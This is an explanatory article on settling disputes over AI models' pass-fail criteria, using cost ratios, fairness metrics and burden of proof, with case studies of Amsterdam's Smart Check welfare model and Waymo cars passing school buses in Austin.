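# Settling disputes between developers and affected communities over a model's pass-fail criteria

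## What a pass-fail criterion is and who sets it

A pass-fail criterion is a rule for deciding, from an AI model's test results, whether the model may be used. Companies and public bodies apply such rules before they release a chatbot, a cancer detector or a fraud screen. Sometimes the rule is in a signed document, and sometimes whoever approves the launch never writes it down. People affected by the model may disagree with the rule because they count harms that the developer left out, distrust the test, or want a different balance of errors. A patient, for example, may prefer several false alarms to one missed tumour. AI has no settled procedure for such disputes, though standards bodies, environmental reviewers and medical device regulators have long had to handle similar ones.

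### One criterion, four parts

Take a welfare agency that buys a model to pick out benefit applications for investigation. The European Commission's help desk for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses nearly the same example. It classes the system as high-risk even though a human case handler takes over after the flag, because a flag can bring scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Suppose the developer adopts this rule: *on 10,000 of last year's applications, the model must flag no more than 2% of the people whose applications had nothing wrong with them.*

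That sentence has four parts. One is the harm definition, which specifies which outcomes count against the model and for whom. Here only a wrong flag counts, so the criterion ignores missed fraud and whether an investigation holds up someone's rent money for two days or two months. The phrase "nothing wrong" also needs defining. The help desk's example covers inaccuracies as well as fraud, so an applicant who misread a form could count as correctly flagged under one definition and wrongly flagged under another.

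The measure is the quantity that represents the harm, in this case the share of blameless applicants whom the model flags. The test is the data and procedure used to calculate that share. Using last year's applications can bias the result, because an agency usually knows which applicants were blameless only among the cases it investigated. It paid the rest without checking. The acceptance threshold is the worst result on the measure at which the model still passes, here 2%.

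### The setting and the verdict

The model gives each application a score, say from 0 to 100, and the agency investigates every application that scores above a cut-off, called the operating threshold. This threshold is a setting of the model, like the sensitivity of a smoke alarm. People often confuse it with the acceptance threshold, which determines whether the model should be used at all.

Moving the setting trades one kind of error for another. A false positive is a wrong flag and a false negative is a missed case. With invented figures, in which 200 of the 10,000 applications have something wrong with them and 9,800 do not, two settings of one model might compare like this:

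| | Operating threshold 70 | Operating threshold 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 90 |
| False positives | 380 | 110 |
| False negatives | 80 | 110 |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ 9,800 blameless applicants) | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 76% | 55% |
| Share of bad applications found | 60% | 45% |

At the higher setting, the model wrongly flags 270 fewer people but misses 30 more bad applications. Under the developer's 2% rule, it fails at 70 and passes at 85. If the rule were that it must find at least half of the bad applications, it would pass at 70 and fail at 85. If the rule were that no more than half of the flagged people may be blameless, it would fail at both settings. A developer can truthfully report that the model wrongly flags about 1% of honest applicants even when most of the people under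 investigation have done nothing wrong. Any criterion also has to specify the operating threshold at which it applies, because otherwise the agency can pass the model at 85 and run it at 70.

### What "accurate" leaves undecided

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is 95.4% at the first setting and 97.8% at the second. A program that flags nobody scores 98%, more than at either setting. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) start with the same problem in a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that never reports it could score about as well. In their legal and technical analysis, they find four choices behind any claim of accuracy: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to put the acceptance threshold.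 The first two determine the measure and the third determines the test. They treat the definition of harm as part of choosing the metric. In a dispute, the definition is better kept separate, because two sides can agree on a metric and still be counting different events.

Balancing is where a value judgement is easiest to miss. A common way to merge two metrics is the F-score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of bad applications found):

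F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The parameter β sets the weight given to recall. With β = 1, the benefits model scores 0.34 at the lower setting and 0.45 at the higher one, so the higher setting wins. With β = 2, the scores are 0.46 and 0.45, so the lower setting wins despite its 270 extra wrong flags. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that an outsider who sees only the combined score can hardly recover the values that went into it, and they recommend reporting the metrics separately. They add that any fixed weighting of one error against another assumes that the harms are comparable, which some ethicists deny when one of the harms is a death.

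Developers also make choices about the test data. A developer can match the population's share of women and of each ethnic group but still get the combinations wrong, and so miss a high error rate among, say, Black women. The obvious yardstick for the acceptance threshold is the human who does the job now, but someone must decide whether to use the average human or the best one. A model that replaces a dermatologist's check-up arguably has to beat the dermatologist, while one that only adds a check to a family doctor's visit may not have to.

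Developers will find little published guidance on where to set a pass-fail threshold. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. Nearly half the measures concerned fairness. The papers seldom explained how a measure related to harm people experience, or what value should make anyone change a design or hold back a launch.

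### What the law leaves to the developer

The AI Act does not set the number either. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and developers ("providers" in the Act) to declare that level in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds only that the level should suit the system's purpose and the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 9* page requires developers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. It also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but this wording does not specify who makes that judgment.

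In practice, the developer usually judges whether its own model passes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, provided they keep documentation that lists their metrics, justifies them and gives accuracy for relevant groups. Authorities can inspect this documentation later. Providers give the instructions for use to the deployer, the body that uses the model on people, but the Act does not require them to give either document to the applicant.

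An earlier draft of the AI Act came closer to involving outsiders. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the versions then under negotiation. The European Parliament wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable and developers to involve experts and external stakeholders, where relevant, in reducing it. The final article has neither phrase. The stakeholders appear instead in the European Commission's *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which sets out what providers "should" do.

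Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued against limiting public input on which risks are acceptable. Calling a risk acceptable means deciding what an activity is worth and how much weight each group's interests get, and engineering skill does not qualify anyone to decide that for others. Commercial providers also have an interest in settling every doubt in whatever way lowers their costs. They therefore want affected groups to have a say and regulators with political legitimacy to guide the judgement. They do not object to considering costs, since precautions can make a useful system more expensive or less useful, which hurts the public too. They report that when the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risk "as far as possible" regardless of economics, some consultants told their clients to put the cost analysis in a separate document, so companies still weighed costs but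 out of sight.

Their case for hearing affected people is strong, but it does not show, and they do not claim, that affected people should make the final decision. Applicants know what a six-week delay does to a household, but they may be wrong about how often the model causes one.

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, set their start at 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late national authorities and late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only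 one harmonised standard as published, on quality management. A system already in use when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using a flagging model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it until August 2030 without having to meet the Act's accuracy rule.

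The best-known American counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes it with a playbook of suggested actions, now under revision. *Measure*, the chapter on testing, advises organisations to define acceptable limits for performance, record the metrics they considered and rejected, and collect feedback from end users and "potentially impacted communities". The framework also calls for consulting affected communities about assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". That condition is circular, because by this wording an organisation with a high tolerance for risk has less need to consult the people who would bear it.

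### Who counts as affected

Affected people are those who bear the consequences of a model's decisions or errors, whether or not they use it. The benefits model affects applicants, but the agency buys it, a caseworker uses it, and the developer may be a software company that has never met an applicant. Applicants cannot go to another provider, and Recital 58 of the Act, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, describes them as typically dependent on the benefits and in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities.

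The three groups' interests differ because the errors affect them differently. A developer who listens closely to its customer will hear about caseload and money recovered. A wrong flag wastes the agency's time, which the agency can count, but it can also cause an applicant to miss a rent payment, which the agency mostly can't count. With a skin cancer app, by contrast, the same person may buy it, use it and suffer from its mistakes, and can at least stop using it.

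Affected people also disagree among themselves. Missed fraud costs taxpayers money, and if the budget is fixed, it can cost honest claimants too. Someone who was wrongly investigated could reasonably want a different operating threshold from someone waiting for a payment from the same fund. For the most capable general models, the affected group may be the entire public, which makes it even harder to decide who speaks for it.

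When nobody contests the developer's criterion, it prevails, which can happen without bad faith. The launch decision has a deadline, and the developer already has a dataset, a measure and a threshold. An applicant sees only a letter about one investigation, while the false positive rate becomes visible only across thousands of cases, which the agency and its supplier hold. The agency could object, but wrong flags harm it least. Even a developer that never writes down an acceptance threshold applies one, because releasing the model means accepting its error rate.

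## Finding out what the two sides disagree about

When affected people contest a criterion, the two sides often use the same words, such as "biased", "unsafe" or "disproportionate", to mean different things. A claimant who calls a welfare model biased may mean that it makes more mistakes about people like her, that the developer tested it on people unlike her, or that no agency should score her at all. Retraining the model could resolve a complaint about mistakes, but not an objection to being scored. Anyone trying to settle the dispute needs to know which complaint she is making before proposing a remedy.

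### Five kinds of disagreement

The two sides may disagree about the definition of harm, the measurement (both the measure and the test), the facts, or the acceptance threshold. They may also disagree about authority, meaning whether the model should exist and who gets to decide that. Each of these five kinds of disagreement has a question that reveals it, and each side should answer all five questions before seeing the other's answers.

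| Kind | Question for both sides | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | If the model met every standard you could name, would you accept it? Who is entitled to decide? | A law, a contract, or a decision by a body with the power to make it |
| Harm definition | Which events count as failures, and for whom? | Evidence of what happens to people afterwards can narrow the gap, but someone must still decide what counts |
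| Measurement | Which figure would you calculate, and on whose cases? | A comparison of the test cases with real ones, and a reasoned choice of metric |
| Facts | What do you expect that figure to be? | A test that both sides accept in advance, or a recount |
| Acceptance threshold | If the figure turned out to be X, would you pass the model? | A decision, informed by how well the present method does and how many wrong flags each side would accept to avoid one missed case |

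Asking in this order saves work. If one side would reject even a perfect model, the parties can take that question to whoever has the power to decide it instead of spending a year on error rates. They also need to know which figure they mean before they can usefully argue about it, and roughly what its value is before they can argue about whether it is good enough.

People can easily mistake a disagreement about which measure to use for a disagreement about facts. In the invented benefits example above, the agency could quote the false positive rate of 3.9%, while a claimants' group could quote the false discovery rate of 76%. Each might accuse the other of lying, even though a recount would confirm both figures. The two sides need to decide whether they care more about the risk of flagging a blameless applicant or about how far a caseworker should trust a flag.

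The two sides have a threshold dispute when they agree on the model's error rate but disagree about whether it is low enough. The developer may be comparing that rate with the error rate of the people who do the job now, while the affected group may be comparing it with no errors at all. More testing of the model will not resolve this, but measuring how often the current staff make mistakes might.

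The authority question also helps show whether either side's position depends on the model's results. A developer should be able to name a result that would stop the launch, because otherwise it has no criterion to defend. Affected people who would refuse the model at any error rate may have good reasons, but lowering the error rate would not resolve their objection.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

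All five kinds occurred in one dispute in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. Until then, caseworkers had made that choice. Investigators can demand bank statements and in some cases visit homes unannounced. According to a city official's figures, more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms.

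The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and after two more meetings, it advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, records three reasons. The council held that treating age and some other characteristics as risk factors for fraud was discriminatory. It thought processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

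The city responded by removing age and other variables that could introduce bias, and it took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. The final model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. But the city still planned to score every applicant, and it did not ask the elected council whether to go ahead. Councillors first heard of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

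Removing age answered a specific complaint, but the complaint about data was a disagreement over what counts as harm, and the city never accepted the council's definition. The council thought it harmed honest people to process their records in this way, even if they were never flagged. The city counted the harm of being investigated without cause. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, defends the model's "proportionality" by saying that better predictions mean fewer unnecessary investigations. The council had used nearly the same word about processing the data of everyone who applied, a harm that greater accuracy would not reduce.

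The council wrote that the model was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Whether that figure is right is a factual question, and the answer depends on whether honest mistakes count, since Smart Check looked for those too. Even if both sides agreed on the figure, they could still disagree about the acceptance threshold, meaning whether the rate is high enough to justify scoring everybody.

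### One model, four measures of fairness

The city now had to decide what "unbiased" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account by one of the three newsrooms, gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
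| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ blameless applicants) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The table therefore supports both the claim that the model is biased against foreigners and the claim that it is biased against the Dutch. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, equalising one of these measures between them generally makes another unequal, for reasons the next section explains.

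The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that wrongful investigations hurt people, so groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that rate as a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, but it can leave blameless applicants in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. By the figures above, about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones were blameless. If the city had brought the wrongly flagged share to 15% in both groups, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 40.3), against 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant (15 ÷ 53.0).

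The same arithmetic casts doubt on the test population. It implies that roughly half or more of the applicants in each group deserved investigation, while the city's caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports found the same imbalance in the training data, which the city drew from past investigations. The definition of a correct answer was also uncertain, because an application counted as wrongly flagged if a human expert decided it had not merited investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

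The first model did badly on the city's chosen measure. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. The model never used nationality, but other characteristics can stand in for it. By contrast, the city found that its caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, giving more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant had deserved investigation or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. A model trained on this data is less likely to associate the characteristics of non-Western applicants with errors. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did a bias against full-time parents that the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart,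 a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing broad groups could also leave the model unfair to combinations of them, such as women with a migration background.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

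The city and Lighthouse Reports give conflicting accounts of the pilot's overall performance. The city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased but the chance of finding an application that deserved one barely changed. It suspects the operating threshold was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

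Both accounts are open to doubt. The city has an interest in ending a failed project respectably. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals the city calculated, because privacy law kept the individual records closed. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also points out that the model replaced the old process during the pilot, so there are no caseworkers' results from the same months to compare it with. Still, whether false positives rose or fell is a factual question, and a table of applications, flags and confirmed errors before and during the pilot would largely answer it.

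The two sides' accounts of bias may both be true. In an invented example, a model wrongly flags 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, so women are 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. A pilot of this size can therefore show a clear difference between groups without proving that the next 1,600 applications would show it too.

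Some staff wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed in April 2024.

No finite test can meet an acceptance threshold of certainty, and the caseworkers would have failed it too. By stopping, Amsterdam returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". But De Zwart had advised the city to stop because it had not shown that the model was necessary or useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. On that view, matching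 the caseworkers would not have been enough.

### How the wrong diagnosis fails

The Participation Council asked the city to stop, and the city responded with a better set of variables and then a better-balanced model. Even if the reweighting had worked perfectly, it would not have answered the objections to using everyone's data and to the lack of democratic control. The council had stopped taking part by then. De Koning later said that the whole council was never going to support Smart Check, which he attributed to emotion and fear of another scandal. Dutch benefit recipients had some reason for fear, since a national fraud-detection scandal had led the government to resign in 2021. But if he was right that no version would have satisfied the council, the city had cause to put the question of authority to its elected councillors in March 2022. It did so two years later, after spending an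 estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and testing the model on people who needed benefits.

The Participation Council could only advise, so the city did no wrong merely by overruling it. The tests also revealed facts that neither side knew at the start, including the caseworkers' bias. But the city owed the council an answer to its objection from someone with the power to say yes or no. The council cannot renew the objection, because the city has since repealed the ordinance that established the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

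Officials can also mistake a question of fact for one of principle. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, recalled wanting to know whether the model would help or hurt her, and a test can answer much of that question. She also said the council opposed the pilot partly because of possible discrimination. An official who dismissed the council as being against algorithms in general would have missed a prediction about bias that the city could check. The city's own first test bore out that prediction two months later.

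### School buses in Austin

A 2025 dispute in Texas was about how to define harm. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In November, Austin's school district (Austin ISD) wrote to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, one of them with a student still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that new software was in place. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road during school bus hours until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

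Waymo refused, and the district's police chief told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", Futurism reported. Waymo based its public case for safety on injuries, claiming 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

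Both sets of figures can be right. None of the passes injured a child, so they did not affect Waymo's injury rate. The district, like traffic law, counted each pass as a failure whether or not anyone was hurt. The rule against passing buses is meant to prevent children from being hit, so a lower injury rate does not resolve the district's complaint.

The district's count was also weak because it gave no rate. Its bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus for each. The test would also have to cover the remote workers who assist the cars, as well as the software. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote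 worker a message asking whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The two sides also had different thresholds. A guarantee of compliance allows no illegal passes, while Waymo compared itself with human drivers. Yet Waymo's safety board decided on a recall even after looking at how often humans pass school buses. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blamed a software change that led cars to move off when the software assessed them as blocking the bus. As for authority, Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The district's police could ticket Waymo, and had done so 25 times by March 2026, but the cars kept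 running when the company declined to pause them.

Whether the software fix worked is still an open question of fact. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements could be true if the incidents happened mostly in the winter, but the regulator is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

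## Putting both sides' thresholds on one scale

Two people can agree about every error a model makes and still disagree about whether to use it, because one minds missed cases more and the other minds wrong flags more. Each person's cost ratio, written *w*, is the harm they assign to a missed case divided by the harm they assign to a wrong flag. A person with a ratio of 8 would accept up to eight wrong flags to avoid one missed case, while a person with a ratio of 1 thinks the two errors are equally bad. Once both sides have stated their ratios, anyone with the test results can work out which operating threshold each side should want, and whether that side should want the model at all.

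### From a cost ratio to an operating threshold

Take one benefit application, and let *p* be the probability that something is wrong with it. Flagging it does harm only if the application is in order, so the expected harm is 1 − p, counting one wrong flag as one unit. Leaving it alone does harm only if something is wrong, so the expected harm is w × p. Flagging is the less harmful choice when w × p is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to:

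p > 1 ÷ (1 + w)

Someone with a ratio of 1 should therefore flag applications with more than a 50% chance of a problem, and someone with a ratio of 8 should flag those above 11%. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from a threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats any patient with at least a 5% chance of a disease. That doctor acts as if leaving the disease untreated were 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. In the same way, a developer that picks an operating threshold is acting on a cost ratio, even if it has never discussed one.

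American criminal justice has used a wide range of ratios. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) provisionally counted wrongly predicting that someone would miss a court date as twice as bad as failing to predict a no-show, which makes w 0.5. Philadelphia's probation department chose 2.6 for a tool that predicts serious crime, after using 10 for an earlier model that predicted homicide, according to the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs. A murder is worse than most serious crimes, so the two figures need not conflict. But officials and researchers worked out the 2.6 together, and people on probation might have chosen another number.

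The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of applications scored at 20% have a problem. Many models aren't calibrated. Suppose a developer trains a model on past cases, half of which had a problem, then uses it on applications, only 7% of which do. If nobody corrects for the change, a score of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 7%. An agency that flags scores above 50% to weigh the two errors equally would then accept about 13 wrong flags for each problem found among applications scored near 50%. Amsterdam's welfare model had this kind of mismatch, which Lighthouse Reports links to the model's poor calibration.

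To check calibration, people can group the test cases by score and count how many in each group had a problem. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods, describes how developers can correct scores that fail this check. Both steps are worth doing before any argument about values because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, calibrated scores let people change the threshold to suit a new cost ratio without retraining the model. The two sides can then accept the same model and argue only about where to set the threshold.

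### A worked example

In this invented example, 700 of 10,000 applicants have a real problem with their application. The model's strict setting flags few people, and its lenient setting flags many. If one missed case does as much harm as w wrong flags, then total harm, measured in units of one wrong flag, is w times the number of missed cases plus the number of wrong flags.

| | No model | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
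|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 0 | 280 | 560 |
| Missed cases | 700 | 420 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 0 | 372 | 1,860 |
| Total harm | 700w | 420w + 372 | 140w + 1,860 |
| Total harm at w = 1 | **700** | 792 | 2,000 |
| Total harm at w = 3 | 2,100 | **1,632** | 2,280 |
| Total harm at w = 8 | 5,600 | 3,732 | **2,980** |

The strict setting finds 280 problems but raises 372 wrong flags, or about 1.33 per problem. Anyone who would accept fewer than 1.33 wrong flags to find one problem should prefer no model. The lenient setting finds another 280 problems but adds 1,488 wrong flags, or about 5.31 per additional problem. The strict setting is therefore best for anyone who would accept between 1.33 and 5.31 wrong flags per problem, and the lenient one for anyone who would accept between 5.31 and about 53. Anyone who would accept more than that should want the agency to investigate everybody.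 *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies the same test in medicine, where a model is worth using only if it beats both treating every patient and treating none.

Say the developer's ratio is 8 and a claimants' group's is 1. The developer wants the lenient setting and the claimants want no model. Both positions are consistent, and measuring the same error rates more precisely would not change either one, but a better model might. The claimants would accept the strict setting if its wrong flags fell from 372 to below 280 while it found as many problems, which gives the developer a target.

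A real model can also do more harm than no model. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), a published letter about Philadelphia's homicide model, calculated that at the department's own ratio of 10, flagging nobody would have done substantially less harm than using the model. The harms would have been equal at a ratio of 15.

A model can be wrong about most of the people it flags and still be worth using for someone who considers missed cases much worse than false alarms. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) forecast violent crime after release using a ratio of 8, meaning that one missed case counted as much as 8 false alarms. In one of its tables, 11,246 forecasts of violence were wrong and 1,975 were right, or about 5.7 wrong for each right one. Someone with a ratio of 8 would therefore prefer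 these forecasts to predicting no violence at all, but someone with a ratio of 5 would not.

The figure to compare with w is the number of extra wrong flags for each extra problem found, not total wrong flags divided by total missed cases. The same work reports an "empirical cost ratio" of 7.4, which is its 11,246 wrong flags divided by its 1,527 missed cases. Years earlier, the letter about the homicide model had objected to treating such a quotient as a cost ratio. In the invented example, the lenient setting produces 13 wrong flags for every missed case, yet it is the best choice for anyone whose ratio is between 5.31 and 53.

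A developer should also ask affected people for their ratio rather than guess it. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports experiments with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of them, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that decided welfare claims faster but wrongly rejected more of them. On average, Americans accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections for each week saved, and Britons about 5. Claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. The gaps are modest, and participants traded speed against errors rather than one kind of error against another, but a survey of the general public would not have shown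 these gaps.

### When people already do the job

An agency that rejects a model usually goes on choosing cases by hand, and it rarely does so without errors. Suppose that the agency's caseworkers find 350 of the 700 problems and wrongly flag 900 people. Their total harm is 350w + 900, or 1,250 for the claimants' group at w = 1 and 3,700 for the developer at w = 8. The claimants, who had preferred no model to either setting, should now prefer the strict setting (792) to the caseworkers. The developer should still prefer the lenient one (2,980). Both sides should then want the model and disagree only about its setting.

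Better caseworkers would reverse this result. If they found 420 problems and wrongly flagged only 300 people, their total harm would be 580 at w = 1 and 2,540 at w = 8, which is lower than the model's at either setting, whichever side's ratio is used. The developer and the claimants could then agree not to use the model without agreeing on values. Measuring the present process can settle disputes that look like conflicts of principle. A claimants' group may answer that the caseworkers' wrong flags don't justify the model's, and that the agency should compare both with investigating fewer people. The table should include that option whenever the agency is free to choose it.

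*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with real cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released. In 1,891 cases, the researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk-scoring formula. A wrong flag here means demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble without it. The formula was harsher than the judge and made more such errors.

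The interim data favoured the judge over the formula if a missed court date counts as up to about 0.6 times as bad as a needless demand for cash, or a new violent crime as up to about 2.9 times as bad. Above those ratios the data did not show which was better, and they did not favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Much of the uncertainty arises because, once a judge demands cash, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without that condition. The same gap affects benefit fraud data. Two opponents who both considered a new violent crime ten times as bad as a needless demand for cash could not use this trial to settle whether the judge or the formula was better.

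### Who has to prove what

The worked example treated the error counts as exact, but a test only estimates them. A model with a true failure rate of *r* has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure. When that chance is below 5%, statisticians say that a clean result rules out the rate at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, it takes 299 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1% (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*) and 2,995 to show one below 0.1% (*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, 2026).

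Kaur examined eight collections of prompts that developers use to test whether a model will produce harmful output, and found them large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even a perfect score on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, cannot show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. But critics go too far when they dismiss every clean result. By Kaur's calculation, a clean run on 520 prompts is nearly 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, so it barely helps the two sides decide which rate is right. These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another, so 300 rewordings of one question should count as closer to one test than to 300.

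When a result leaves room for doubt, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a model fails 3 of 300 tests and the acceptance threshold is a 2% failure rate. Its observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6% or as low as 0.3% (these are the one-sided 95% limits). If the developer must prove that the rate is below 2%, the model fails. If the objector must prove that it is above 2%, the model passes. Over the whole range of results, the two rules compare like this:

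| Failures in 300 tests | Developer must prove the rate is below 2% | Objector must prove the rate is above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 to 10 | Fail | Pass |
| 11 or more | Fail | Fail |

Even if the sides agree on the harm, the measure, the test and the 2% threshold, they could still reach opposite verdicts on most of the results they are likely to see. A criterion therefore needs to state the burden of proof as well as the threshold.

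Several recent proposals put the burden of proof on the developer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* would let software process documents automatically only if the highest plausible error rate is within a set limit. Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026) proposes a procedure for approving AI systems in which an unresolved question does not count as evidence of safety. Ben-Michael and colleagues would keep the human decision except where the algorithm does better even on the least favourable reading of the data. The developer usually holds the data and can pay for more tests, which is a good reason to make it resolve the doubt.

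However, this rule can fail a model that is safe enough. A model whose true failure rate is 1%, half the permitted rate, would pass a 300-case test only about 20% of the time and a 600-case test about 61% of the time. If the model would replace a worse process, every wrongly failed test prolongs the harm that process does. The two sides should therefore agree on the number of test cases along with the burden of proof, before they see any results. With only 300 cases, a developer that has to prove safety is likely to fail even if its model is within the limit, and an objector who has to prove danger is in much the same position.

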